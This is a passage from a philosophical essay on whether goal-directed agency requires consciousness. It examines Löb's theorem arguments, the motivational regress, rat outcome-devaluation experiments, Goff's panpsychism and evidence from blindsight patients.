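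Szangolies's best reply is that the agent only needs to have the belief that the licence describes, without proving that it does. But in his model, having a belief means having proved it, and an agent that has proved q can check the proof and so prove that it has proved q. It can't prove that it lacks a belief. If it could prove that even one sentence had no proof, it would have proved its own consistency, since an inconsistent system proves every sentence. So the undecidable facts about the agent's beliefs concern what it doesn't believe, and lacking a belief never permits it to act.

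The more formal version of Szangolies's argument gives the agent a model of its surroundings, which he grants is equivalent to a stronger system. The agent can then approve a successor that reasons in the weaker system, but to approve one as strong as itself, it would need a still stronger system, so the regress starts again. Szangolies says direct access to intrinsic properties avoids the regress because it requires no further axioms, but then the formal proof no longer describes what the agent does.

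A reader of the thread also objected that a brain has only finitely many states, so it isn't clear how Gödel's theorem applies to it. Szangolies replied that he relies on Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about itself even with unlimited time. This is a fair answer, since a finite machine can store the axioms of arithmetic, and the theorem applies to whatever follows from them. But an agent can only act on a proof it finds, and whether it will find one before a deadline is decidable.

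Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, make a similar point about physics. Mathematicians have proved that some questions about physical models are undecidable, but every such proof relies on something infinite, such as unlimited precision. Nobody has shown that undecidability exists in nature. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands are otherwise sympathetic to the idea that minds might do something no program can, and they urge researchers to take it seriously.

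### The red car

Szangolies is right that a red car doesn't have to prove that it is red, and the colour can have effects, such as making the car easier to see in fog. But the car doesn't experience being red either. The comparison suggests that a fact about an agent can influence what it does without any proof or experience. For example, the planner with 81 sequences to compare doesn't have to prove that it will finish, or be aware that it will.

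Szangolies would answer that the agent, unlike the car, has access to the fact. In the thread he argues that because the statements in question refer to themselves, "their truth is equivalent to access to their truth". This is right in one sense for the agent's beliefs, since an agent that has proved q can also prove that it has. But this access is just another proof, which a theorem-proving program could produce. The claim is wrong for consistency, because Gödel's sentence refers to itself and is true if the system is consistent, but the system has no access to its truth. So no intrinsic property is needed to settle the beliefs the agent can access, and the agent has no access to its own consistency, where such a property was supposed to help.

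The analogy with models of arithmetic doesn't close this gap. Two models with the same structure make the same sentences true. So if an undecidable sentence is true in one model and false in another, the models must differ in structure, for instance because only one has extra numbers. Intrinsic properties are supposed to be what could differ even if the structure stayed the same, so they can't explain why the sentence's truth value differs between the models.

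The example of the box with switches and lamps has the same problem. The agent's behavior depends on how it reads the switches, but Szangolies writes this reading on the agent's tape as a list of pairs, and a program could store the same list. One could define "structure" more narrowly, as whatever a theory can prove. Some facts would then go beyond structure, but we would have no reason to think they were intrinsic in Russell's sense or that anyone felt them.

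Szangolies also appealed to how seeing an unevenly lit wall picks out the relation "brighter than". But a light meter also responds to brightness and ignores the other relations between points on the wall, because its maker built it that way. This suggests that, although people experience brightness, a system doesn't need the experience to pick out the relation.

It is also unclear what turns an intrinsic property into an experience. Intrinsic properties alone are not enough, since Szangolies denies that stones have experiences. He also denies that access to one's own description is enough, because a program that can read its own code "does not thereby acquire knowledge of its own self". But such a program depends on a computer to run it, just as von Neumann's machine depends on its surroundings for spare parts and for the laws by which they fit together. A running program is also a physical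 pattern of voltages on a chip, and it can cause the chip to copy that pattern.

In the thread, Szangolies allows that a chip could contain the right process, but he does not say which physical fact would distinguish it from a chip that only computes the process. Bacteria are another hard case. A bacterium reads and copies its own DNA, it has whatever intrinsic properties matter has, and Stepney and Kendon think it can represent things. Szangolies could accept that bacteria have experiences or add a condition to exclude them, but Löb's theorem gives no basis for choosing between these options.

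He does suggest an experiment. If the process happens in the loops between the cortex and the thalamus, researchers could check whether the loops stay active under anaesthesia. He says in the thread that continued activity would be evidence against his hypothesis. If the activity stopped, the loops would be a better candidate for the basis of consciousness. But other theories also expect communication between distant parts of the brain to break down under anaesthesia, so the result would not show that intrinsic properties approve the brain's next state.

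### The comparison with Lucas and Penrose

Lucas argued that a mind can see the truth of a Gödel sentence that the equivalent machine cannot prove. The standard reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this conditional too. To assert the sentence itself, Lucas would have to know that the system equivalent to his own mind is consistent. Nobody has inspected such a system, and people often discover that they have believed contradictory things. Penrose argues that mathematicians can still be sure that their methods are sound, but few logicians accept his argument.

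Szangolies avoids this reply as long as he claims only that the agent's system is consistent, and not that the agent knows it. The system's consistency is then like the redness of the car, and the agent need not feel it. If he claims that the agent does know it, as he sometimes seems to in the thread, he needs to give the same explanation as Lucas. He could say that the agent knows it through experience, but a feeling of certainty would not show that the system was consistent, since people also feel certain of things that are false.

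Even if Lucas were right that minds are not machines, it would not follow that agency needs consciousness. His argument rests on what people can do when they think about formal systems, and a rat that presses a lever for food is not thinking about formal systems.

Some parts of Szangolies's argument are correct. Löb's theorem prevents an agent from proving in general that an equally strong successor will reason correctly. Von Neumann's machine shows how a system can use a complete description of itself without containing an endless series of smaller copies, and the action criterion is equivalent to its fixed point. But the step from models of arithmetic to intrinsic properties is only an analogy, and the step from intrinsic properties to experience is a conjecture. Agents also don't have to prove that their actions will work, the criterion doesn't select an action, and an undecidable licence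 gives the agent no basis for acting. At most, the argument supports the claim that agents that deliberately redesign themselves need to represent themselves, which a program can do whether or not it feels anything.

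## Can only feeling end the question of why to care?

A program could represent itself, the kitchen and the apple in perfect detail and still have no reason to prefer eating the apple to leaving it on the table. *The Motivational Regress*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from this observation. It concludes that a brain like ours could not get from reasoning to action unless some things mattered to it for their own sake, and that things matter to such a brain by being felt. The argument uses no theorems, so the objections to Szangolies's use of Löb's theorem don't affect it.

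### Where reasons run out

Philosophers have long thought that reasons for wanting things must end somewhere. Aristotle argued that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would never end and our desires would be empty. David Hume described a man who exercises for his health. The man wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain, so his series of reasons ends in something he feels.

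The essayist locates the series in the brain. Simple organisms respond to stimuli in fixed ways, for instance by moving towards light. An animal that can pause, imagine a few futures and choose among them will usually do better, because predators and prey have habits that it can learn. In people this capacity has grown to include long plans and thoughts about what might have happened. The essayist calls it the Planner, meaning a set of abilities spread across the brain, not a little man in the head.

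To choose, the Planner needs to know which outcomes are good. An outcome can be good in itself, or good because it leads to something else that is good. If nothing is good in itself, every answer invites another question:

1. Why hunt? Because the organism needs food.
2. Why does that matter? Because it will die without food.
3. Why does that matter? Because the Planner will then stop working.
4. Why does that matter?

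A pure reasoning system cannot answer the last question, why it should care, because nothing has value for it by default, not even its own existence. The essayist infers that the Planner would stall.

The series is vicious if each goal has to get all its value from the next, as in the community where nobody has any money to lend. But an agent with such goals wouldn't necessarily "stall". If the planner that compares 81 sequences scores them all at zero, and its program breaks ties by taking the first option, it will carry out the first sequence on its list, regardless of where that sequence leads. So the regress shows that goal-directed action requires some outcomes to have a value that doesn't come from other outcomes, but it doesn't show what gives them that value.

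### What the signals have to do

The essayist's answer is valence, the positive or negative character of a state. Evolution wired certain signals so that the Planner treats them as good or bad without needing a reason. The essay sets four requirements for such signals, and the hunger pang of the woman in the kitchen meets all of them:

- It pulls at her directly, and she can't reason it away. The longer she goes without food, the harder it pulls.
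- It bears on something she can decide. She can override it if she is fasting. Some pains are too strong to override, but they can still teach her what to avoid next time. Her liver enzymes send her no such signal, because there is nothing for her to decide about them.
- She can tell what it means. Hunger differs from thirst and from a burn, so she looks for food and not for water or a bandage.
- It steers her towards what natural selection favours, such as survival and reproduction. This includes the future, so she buys apples on Saturday for the days ahead.

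The last requirement brings in a self. The essayist compares the Planner to a manager whom an owner has hired to run a business. The owner wants the manager to care about the business next year as well as today. In the same way, a Planner that is to gather firewood in autumn has to treat the cold of January as its own problem. According to the essay, evolution achieved this by attaching valenced signals to the brain's model of the body. The result was a model of a self that lasts over time, and the Planner takes itself to be that self. (Michael Timothy Bennett has a more formal theory in which selves also grow out of valence.)

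### Why not just a number?

The essayist rejects each of the simpler ways to give a planner values. The Planner could receive a bare stimulus indicating that the body's water reserves are down to 3%, but information alone would not push it to act. If anger were only a red tint over the visual field, with no feeling attached, an angry person would have no more reason to act than someone wearing red glasses.

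Fixed weights for food, drink and sleep create a problem whether or not the Planner receives them. If the weights drive behaviour directly, they bypass the Planner, and the animal again responds in fixed ways. If the Planner receives them as inputs, they are more data, and the Planner needs some higher objective to determine how to use them.

A single built-in objective, such as "stay alive", would end the regress, and the essayist accepts that chess programs and thermostats work this way, but argues that evolution could not have installed one in us. Natural selection modifies existing animals, and each generation has to survive on the drives it has. The brain receives no measure of the animal's overall fitness, only separate signals of varying strength, such as hunger, fear and loneliness. Even if a mutation had supplied the objective, it would have helped only an animal clever enough to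 work out every action from it. By the time such an animal existed, the older drives would have been serving much the same purpose.

This is plausible as history. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on why people want so many different things, similarly argues that we have many drives because it is hard to build a creature that reasons from genetic fitness to action. People have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, so for most of our past nobody could have had genetic fitness as an explicit goal.

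But the history rules out only one kind of built-in value, and an animal can still have many small ones. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) describes the common assumption in psychology and biology that evolution supplies innate rewards and punishments, which researchers represent as positive and negative numbers. Some of these numbers change with the animal's state, so food is worth more to a hungry animal.

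Suppose the woman's brain values resting at 4, a burn at −20, and food at 10 times her hunger, which runs from 0 to 1. If her hunger is 0.8, fetching the apple scores 8, so she gets up. If it is 0.2, fetching the apple scores 2, so she stays where she is. If her hunger is 0.8 but the apple is in a hot oven and she has no gloves, fetching it scores 8 − 20 = −12, so she stays where she is. She can resolve the conflict between food and burns by adding their values, without any further objective.

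The essayist would reply that these numbers are only data. A stored 8 does nothing by itself, just as the Tortoise's premises did nothing by themselves. But the rule of taking the option with the highest score does move the planner, and this rule is a disposition, not another datum. The dilemma about weights, that they either bypass the Planner or have no effect until it finds a reason to care about them, leaves out this possibility. The Planner plans by using the weights to compare outcomes. The comparison with shouting department heads suggests such a mechanism, since each head's loudness is a weight and the loudest usually wins.

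It also isn't clear that a planner without values ever existed. Ainslie (2025), in *Cognition and valence as chicken and egg*, proposes that motivational force evolved alongside cognition. The essay's own history also suggests this, since every generation already had drives when its ability to plan improved. If so, the first plan could begin without an answer to "why pursue this?"

### From mattering to feeling

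After setting out the first requirement, the essayist admits that the account is "purely functional". Circuits push and pull the Planner in different directions, but nothing so far implies that the signals are felt.

Near the end, the essayist argues that once the Planner takes itself to be the self, low blood sugar appears to it as "my hunger" and damage to the body as "my pain". Because these states matter to the Planner, the essayist concludes that there is something it is like, from its point of view, to be in them. The essayist adds that if the Planner couldn't feel these states, they would not move it to act.

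The last claim needs an argument. "Matter" has two meanings here: a signal can matter because it changes what the system does, or because the system feels it as good or bad. The regress shows at most that some signals must matter in the first sense, and each of the four requirements concerns that sense too. An engineer could check that a signal interrupts a plan, grows stronger as the body's need grows, carries a label that distinguishes hunger from thirst, and attaches to a model of a lasting self, without knowing whether anyone felt it. The woman's pang does these things and is also felt, but we can't infer from this whether it does them because it is felt.

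The essayist expects this objection and replies that nothing further remains to explain. On this view, experience just is the flux of wants, fears and imaginings that such a system would have, and anyone who asks why it feels like something is assuming an extra ingredient that nobody has identified. Many philosophers accept a view of this kind. But then the conclusion that the system feels anything rests on identifying feeling with a certain organisation, and the regress explains only why evolution produced that organisation. An agent that ended the regress in some other way, such as with a table of numbers and a rule for comparing them, might lack the organisation and so might feel nothing. The essayist limits the claim to brains with our evolutionary history, so such an agent would refute only the more general claim that a regress stopper must be conscious.

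A defender could say that the numbers in the table don't justify caring about food. The woman can still ask why food should be worth 10, whereas the badness of pain seems to need no further justification. This may be true, but it is about which goals are worth having. If pain is bad in itself, Hume's man has a good reason to avoid sickness. A gambler who is disposed to bet on black after five reds has no such reason, but he still bets. What moves an agent to pursue a goal need not justify it, and the agent can pursue even a worthless goal with great skill.

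### A watermelon in Palermo

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, psychologists who study how animals learn, reach a similar conclusion from experiments. Their chapter in *Pleasures of the Brain* opens with a story from Dickinson's holiday in Sicily. Thirsty one afternoon, he ate watermelon for the first time and found it delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was violently sick. A couple of days later he was thirsty again and went back for more watermelon. He felt briefly nauseous when he saw the slices, but he dismissed the feeling, took a bite and found the watermelon disgusting. He has avoided it ever since.

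Animals and people readily come to dislike a new flavour if they are ill within hours of tasting it. So Dickinson already had an aversion to watermelon when he set out for the square, even though he strongly desired it. He and Balleine built a theory around this episode, in which two systems control behaviour. One consists of reflexes and habits, and hunger, thirst and illness affect it directly. The other chooses actions using beliefs about their outcomes and the values of those outcomes. An aversion doesn't affect this second system until the animal meets the food again. In their theory, conscious feeling connects the two systems. By experiencing the taste and the disgust together, Dickinson learned that watermelon was no longer worth having.

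They then put rats through the same sequence. Thirsty rats learned in a single session to press a lever for sugar water, which was new to them, and immediately afterwards the experimenters injected them with a mild toxin that upset their stomachs. Later the rats could press the lever again, but it produced nothing. If it had delivered sugar water, the rats could have discovered during the test that it tasted bad. Without it, they had to rely on the value they had stored. Before the test, some of the rats had tasted the sugar water again in a separate cage. In a further experiment, some received ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, before this second taste.

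| Between the illness and the test | Lever pressing in the test |
|---|---|
| No further taste of the sugar water | As if the illness had not happened |
| A taste in a separate cage | Very little |
| A taste in a separate cage, after ondansetron | More than after a taste without the drug |

Ondansetron affected the rats only if it was in their bodies while they were tasting, not when they received it at the time of the test.

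### Outcome devaluation and incentive learning

The unrewarded test is part of outcome devaluation, the standard way to find out whether an action is goal-directed. The experimenter trains an animal to perform an action for some outcome, makes the outcome less valuable, and then checks whether the animal performs the action less. Illness can lower the value, and so can letting the animal eat its fill of one food, which makes that food less attractive but has little effect on the appeal of others.

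*Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* (2026) gives a typical design. Mice that had learned to press a lever for pellets had an hour to eat as much as they liked of either those pellets or their ordinary grain. They then had five minutes with the lever, but pressing it produced no pellets. The next day, each mouse repeated the test after eating the other food. If a mouse presses less after filling up on pellets than on grain, its pressing depends on how much it values the pellets, not just on how hungry it is.

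In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had two levers, each for a different food. All three groups pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten, whatever drugs they had received. The test statistic was F(1,27) = 26.33, so the variation linked to which food they had just eaten was about 26 times as large as the random variation. If eating the food had no effect on pressing, a result at least this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

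An action can stop being goal-directed with practice. Christopher Adams showed in 1982 that rats with extensive practice keep pressing a lever even after the food it delivers has been devalued. Later researchers made such rats sensitive to devaluation again by temporarily switching off a small region of the prefrontal cortex, so the rats had not lost their knowledge of what the lever was for.

Animals also often have to learn what an outcome is worth to them in a new state, a process called incentive learning. In an experiment that Balleine published in 1992, rats learned to press a lever for a new food while they were hungry. Some of them then ate as much ordinary food as they wanted before the test. These full rats pressed as much as before, unless they had earlier eaten the new food while full. Likewise, rats that had learned to press while full did not press more when they were hungry,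 unless they had already eaten the new food while hungry.

Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, list similar results for thirst, drugs, warmth and sex. In one experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for liquid sucrose. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead of hungry, the rats performed the action that had earned sucrose more often, but only if they had previously drunk sucrose while thirsty. Burton and Balleine explain this by "emotional feedback", in which tasting the outcome produces an emotional response and the animal stores a value for the outcome that reflects that response. Habits and learned reactions to signals don't require this step, and a change in hunger alters them at once.

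### Feeling or contact

These experiments are good evidence that an animal often has to come into contact with an outcome before it can revalue it. The ondansetron result shows that contact is not enough, because the rats that tasted the sugar water while on the drug had as much contact with it as the others. How the rat's body reacted during the contact also made a difference.

It is harder to say whether the rat has to feel the reaction. Suppose a rat's brain stores a value of +8 for sugar water. Whenever the rat tastes it, the brain replaces the stored value with the strength of the current reaction, and the higher the stored value, the more the rat presses the lever. After the illness, a rat that doesn't taste the sugar water again keeps its +8 and presses. A rat that tastes it without ondansetron stores its new reaction of −6 and hardly presses, while one that tastes it with ondansetron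 stores +3 and presses a moderate amount. Giving the drug at the test changes nothing, because the value is already in memory. This mechanism reproduces the whole pattern, and we can describe it without mentioning feeling.

Rats can't say what they feel, so the experimenters infer pleasure and disgust from facial reactions, such as licking the lips after sugar and gaping after bitter quinine. Ondansetron reduces disgust reactions to a flavour that the rats associate with illness. Midazolam, a sedative, increases pleasure reactions, and rats that had eaten a food while on it later pressed a lever more for that food. But a facial reaction does not by itself establish a feeling. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found in 1978 that rats still licked and gaped after surgery had disconnected the brainstem from the rest of the brain. An intact rat may well feel disgust when it gapes, and ondansetron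 may well make it feel better. But each drug changes the bodily reaction and the feeling (if there is one) together, so the experiments can't show which of them determines how much the rat values the food.

Dickinson and Balleine compare the interface to a factory sensor that turns the pressure in a tank into a number for a computer, and they grant that evolution could have used a transducer like that, with no consciousness. They claim that in mammals the feeling itself assigns the value instead, though they describe the process that turns a bodily reaction into a feeling as mysterious at present. So even if they are right, mammals need feeling for goal-directed action only because of how they evolved, and a different kind of agent could act on goals without it.

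Dickinson and Balleine think that an animal needs feeling to acquire some of its goals, but not each time it pursues them. The neurologist Antonio Damasio holds that people choose by re-experiencing bodily reactions as they think about their options. On that view, an anti-nausea drug at the time of the test should have made the rats more willing to press, and it didn't. Dickinson and Balleine accept that such reactions can influence a choice, but hold that the stored value of a goal need not involve any feeling, and that the agent can even use it unconsciously. Dickinson, for example, avoids watermelon without feeling ill at the thought of it, and he doesn't know whether he would still dislike the taste.

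People often even acquire a value without contact with the thing they value. If someone tells the woman that the apples in the bowl are poisoned, she will leave them alone, although no apple has ever made her ill. Dickinson and Balleine can accommodate this because they allow sources of value other than pleasure. They might add that she sees poison as bad only because she has felt ill before. That is possible, but no experiment has shown it.

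Another experiment on rats shows that the brain can change its response to an outcome before the animal has ever enjoyed it. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a metal stick would pop out shortly before a squirt of very salty water, and the rats shrank from the stick. Then the experimenters injected chemicals that produce a severe craving for salt. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes how the rats now went straight to the stick and gnawed at it, although no salt water came with it. They had never tasted salt while craving it, so they could not have learned that it would be pleasant.

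The salt experiment seems to contradict the results on incentive learning. Burton and Balleine would reply that approaching a signal is a learned reaction that the body's needs control directly, whereas pressing a lever to get something depends on a stored value. If so, the experiment doesn't refute their account of goal-directed action. But it shows that a need can make an animal want something it has never experienced as pleasant, so the brain has at least one way of turning a need into motivation without the proposed interface.

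People can report what they feel, and their reports match what they do. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), people who have eaten their fill of a food rate its pleasantness as zero and are no longer motivated to get it. Pleasure might be driving the motivation, or fullness might lower both.

### Patients who stop caring

*The Motivational Regress* also appeals to cases where valence has gone wrong. In pain asymbolia, which can follow damage to the insula and nearby regions, patients recognise that they are in pain but aren't bothered by it. Some smile when a doctor pricks them with a pin. They may injure themselves out of curiosity, so they need supervision. The essayist quotes the philosopher Philip Gerrans, who says that the patients experience the pain as happening to their bodies but not as theirs. The essayist takes this as a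 sign that motivation disappears when the unpleasantness does, and that the self is made of valence.

The cases show that a sensation of pain is not enough to make someone avoid injury, but it is less clear that the motivation disappears because the pain isn't unpleasant. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel, who described the condition in 1928, observed that their patient also failed to react to threats, such as a sudden movement towards her face. A threatened blow doesn't hurt yet, so a loss of unpleasantness in pain doesn't obviously explain this. Colin Klein has argued that pain doesn't motivate people with asymbolia because they no longer care about the integrity of their bodies. On his reading, the change in how pain feels is one effect of this loss of caring.

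Akinetic mutism is a more general failure to act. Patients are awake and follow things with their eyes, and many understand speech, but they hardly speak or move unless strongly prompted. Arnts and colleagues describe them as seemingly indifferent to pain, thirst and hunger. One woman who recovered said she had not talked because she had "nothing to say", and that nothing had mattered. Her breathing and heartbeat had continued as usual. The condition usually follows damage to the anterior cingulate cortex and neighbouring parts of the frontal lobes, which help to start and sustain action.

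This is roughly what the essay predicts for a planner without valence. But it would also be expected if the damage had destroyed a mechanism that turns values into action, whether or not the values were felt. Some patients improve on drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other. Drugs that block dopamine make rats less drawn to a signal for food but don't change their facial reactions to the food's taste. So the patients may have lost a kind of drive distinct from pleasure, and their feeling that nothing mattered may have been how they experienced this loss.

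As with blindsight, the damage takes away two things at once, in this case the drive to act and the feeling that anything matters. To show that feeling is necessary, researchers would need a patient who had lost only the feeling and had stopped pursuing goals as a result. A scan could identify such a patient only if researchers already knew which brain processes were the feeling and which only accompanied it.

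### Why pain feels bad

Philip Goff has a different reason for thinking that feelings move us, one that doesn't depend on finding such a patient. In *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), he starts from the fact that our experiences fit our behaviour remarkably well. Pain feels awful, and we try to escape its cause. Food tastes good when we are hungry, and we seek it out. Philosophers call this fit psychophysical harmony.

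William James pointed out in 1890 that if feelings had no effects, it would be puzzling that what hurts tends to be what harms us. Natural selection favours animals that pull away from fire. But if feelings did nothing, an animal that felt delight as it pulled away would survive just as well as one that felt agony, so it would be a matter of luck that burns hurt.

In a world whose laws made agony draw animals towards its source and delight drive them away, natural selection would attach agony to food and delight to fire. The animals would eat well and avoid burns, but they would be miserable at every meal. To explain why we don't live like this, Goff needs feelings not just to have some effect, but to move us in the direction that makes sense given how they feel. A subject in pain has to be disposed to avoid the pain because it is bad.

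Goff is a panpsychist, someone who thinks consciousness is a basic feature of matter, and he thinks this disposition must be basic too. If it had first appeared in brains, natural selection could have produced it only with some earlier luck. He therefore holds that even particles respond to their experience in a rudimentary way, a view he calls pan-agentialism. On this view, an electron's inclinations are so simple that they give it only one thing to do at any moment. It does that thing, and to a physicist it appears to be obeying a law.

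That is a lot to assume in order to explain why burns hurt, and other explanations assume less. Many physicalists think the unpleasantness of pain just is a state that makes an animal try to get away. If they are right, agony that attracts is impossible, and the match between pain and avoidance isn't a lucky coincidence that needs explaining. Goff rejects this view because he thinks we can conceive of the feeling without the behaviour. *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness* (Zietsch, 2024) gives an account based on associative learning that appears to be compatible with physicalism, dualism and panpsychism. It conflicts only with epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects. So someone can agree with James that feelings have effects without concluding that electrons are agents.

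The argument from harmony also starts with beings that have feelings, and tries to explain why those feelings fit their behavior. An agent that felt nothing would have no harmony to explain, so the argument can't show that such an agent is impossible. Goff's own view does imply that every agent is made of conscious matter, but it implies the same about every other physical object. Goff would still have to explain how the inclinations of countless particles combine to form one woman who wants an apple.

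## Do people pursue goals without being aware of it?

Nobody can ask an electron what it is inclined to do, but psychologists can ask people what they were aware of while they acted. Someone who pursued a goal without being aware of it would be a counterexample to the claim that every goal-directed act needs a conscious state. The behaviour would have to track an outcome and its value, and the person would have to be unaware of something that the behaviour depends on. The woman in the kitchen might be unaware of:

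- the stimulus, if she reaches accurately for an apple that she doesn't consciously see
- the goal, if she sees the apple and takes it without knowing that she wants food
- the action, if she gets up in her sleep and eats the apple

A woman who doesn't see an apple may still know that she is looking for food, so being unaware of an object and being unaware of a goal need separate evidence. Most of the evidence comes from people's reports, so when people report nothing, it is safer to conclude that they lacked access to a mental state than that they felt nothing.

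### Steering by things one cannot see

In 2003 two strokes, some weeks apart, destroyed the primary visual cortex on both sides of the brain of a man whom researchers call TN. His eyes were still healthy. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* describes a test in which small white circles appeared at 64 positions on a screen, and he couldn't report a single one. *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (de Gelder, Tamietto and colleagues, 2008) describes how he walked down a corridor full of obstacles. According to Hanover College's account, the researchers had told him that the corridor was empty and that he wouldn't need his cane, and he agreed reluctantly. He stepped around a box and a tripod and didn't bump into anything. Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind* adds that he didn't know he had made any special manoeuvres.

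Blind people sometimes detect obstacles by sound, so the researchers had him repeat the walk with earplugs. The Independent's *Out of mind, out of sight* reports that he did just as well. With a blindfold he started bumping into things, so he must have been using his eyes.

Although TN was unaware of the obstacles, he was aware of his goal, because the experimenters had asked him to walk to the other end of the corridor and he had agreed. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the subject, argues that the walk still shows autonomy, because nobody made him choose between options as experimenters usually do with blindsight patients. Nobody told him to go left at the tripod, but to show that the detours were themselves goal-directed, someone would have to change the value of avoiding the obstacles, for instance by paying him to knock them over, and see whether the detours changed. Without such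 a test, the detours might be automatic corrections, like the ones that keep a walker balanced.

A patient known as DF has a different condition. Carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 damaged the parts of her brain that recognise shapes, but, according to *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, she sees colours, brightness and textures normally. In 1991 Goodale, Milner and colleagues tested her with a slot that could be at any of several angles. She couldn't turn a card to match the slot's angle, but she could post the card through it. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, recounts that in a similar test her hand began turning the right way as soon as it set off. He also describes later experiments that show the limits of this ability:

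| Task | DF's result |
|---|---|
| Turn a card to match the slot without reaching for it | Little or no relation to the slot's angle |
| Post the card through the slot | Accurate |
| Post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole | Smooth on about half the trials, with most errors close to 90 degrees |
| Pick up a block | Finger and thumb open to suit its width |
| Reach for a block 2 seconds after seeing it | Grip no longer depends on its width |

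Healthy people still adjust their grip to the block's width after a delay of 30 seconds. Milner's explanation is that vision has two main pathways in the cortex. One guides movements towards things that are present, and the other supplies memory, recognition and conscious perception. DF's accident destroyed an important part of the second pathway but left most of the first.

Thomas Schenk (2012) disputes this in *No Dissociation between Perception and Action in Patient DF*. He found that the difference between DF's grasping and her judgements of size disappeared when she couldn't feel the object at the end of the reach, so she may have been using touch to make up for what she couldn't see. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) reply in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* that she depends on such feedback no more than healthy people do. If they are right, she uses information about shape to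 grasp objects even though she can't report it.

Either way, DF knew that there was a slot in front of her and that she was supposed to post a card through it, and was unaware only of the slot's angle. *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* also points out that, although she grasps objects skilfully, she often fails to pick the part that suits their use. To hammer in a nail, one has to hold the hammer by its handle, which depends on knowing what the object is and what one wants to do with it. So the vision that she can't report seems to help her carry out an act but not choose one.

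### Why blindsight patients rarely start anything

The psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked in 1986 that thirsty blindsight patients don't try to reach for a glass of water in their blind field. Many researchers have taken this as a sign that people need conscious vision to begin an action, even if they don't need it to guide one. TN's behaviour outside the corridor fits this pattern. He kept using a cane, and when The Independent's reporter watched him two years later, he still asked for someone's arm as he left the test.

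In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips gives some simpler explanations. A thirsty man won't reach for a glass unless he thinks there is one, whether or not he has any experience of it. Most patients can see normally on one side, so they can find a drink much more easily that way. The sight they have left on the blind side is too poor to pick out a glass. A patient known as DB seemed able to tell an X from an O, but he couldn't tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides.

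These explanations show that the patients' passivity is not good evidence that experience is necessary for starting an action, because the patients lack much else besides experience. It could still be necessary. Block's imagined superblindsighter, who knows what is in his blind area without seeing it, would presumably reach for the glass.

Some awareness can even make performance worse. TN at first guessed the emotion on a face correctly about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. By the time The Independent visited him, he had begun to have vague visual impressions, and his score had fallen to 50%. Alan Pegna, who tested him, suspected that TN was trying to interpret the impressions. *Functional blindsight and its diagnosis* similarly describes a patient, JK, whose remaining visual experiences interfere with his movements.

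### How to show that awareness was absent

Phillips doubts that blindsight is unconscious at all. He thinks that the patients see consciously but very badly, and that they say "no" because they are cautious about what counts as seeing. To understand how this could happen, suppose that a faint flash produces a signal in the brain, and that the strength of the signal varies randomly from trial to trial. When there is no flash, it averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. When there is a flash, it averages 1, with the same standard deviation. A cautious observer says "yes, I saw it" only if the signal is above 2:

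1. On trials with a flash, he says "yes" 16% of the time.
2. On trials without one, he says "yes" 2% of the time.
3. If he has to say which of two intervals contained the flash, he picks the one with the stronger signal. Caution makes no difference here, and he is right 76% of the time.

An observer's criterion is his threshold for saying "yes" when asked whether he saw a flash. If his criterion is high, he can deny seeing most flashes yet guess well above chance, although both results come from a single signal. A failure to report something might therefore mean only that the criterion is high. Phillips and Block, who have debated unconscious perception in print, discuss this as the "problem of the criterion".

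There is good evidence that the criterion matters. A patient known as GY lost most of the primary visual cortex on one side of his brain when he was eight. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked him to press a button if he saw something, he hardly ever pressed it for lights in his blind field. When they asked him to press it if he was aware of something, he responded across large parts of the same area. Another patient, SL, first had to choose between "seen" and "guessed", and later rated her experience on a four-level scale. Her "guessed" answers had included some weak experiences, and when she reported no experience at all, she did no better than chance.

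*Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, a March 2026 review, concludes that blindsight seems to disappear when researchers use scales like this. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, a December 2025 study, all eight patients with damage of this kind reported at least an occasional sight or sensation in their blind field, four of them on fewer than 10% of trials.

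But a vague sensation that something happened wouldn't tell GY which way it moved, so it doesn't explain his correct answers. Michel and Lau make this objection in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, and they point out that SL performed at chance in four of her five tasks although she reported awareness on more than half the trials. Their best evidence is an experiment in which researchers showed GY weaker images on his good side, so that he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of good-side trials and 3% of blind-side trials. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so he doesn't seem to have been more cautious on that side in general. However, his bets there were a worse guide to when he was right.

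Phillips can say that GY uses a different criterion on each side because what he experiences on the blind side is so unlike ordinary seeing. Michel and Lau think Phillips is inventing an experience just to explain away its absence. The experiment shows that two equally useful signals can differ greatly in how readily they can be reported, but it can't show that GY felt nothing on the other 97% of trials.

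In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021), Phillips argues that researchers should assume perception is conscious until they have evidence to the contrary. This may be sensible for someone studying vision, because it requires only one kind of perception instead of two. But someone who argues that action requires consciousness needs evidence that the perception was conscious, which this assumption doesn't provide.

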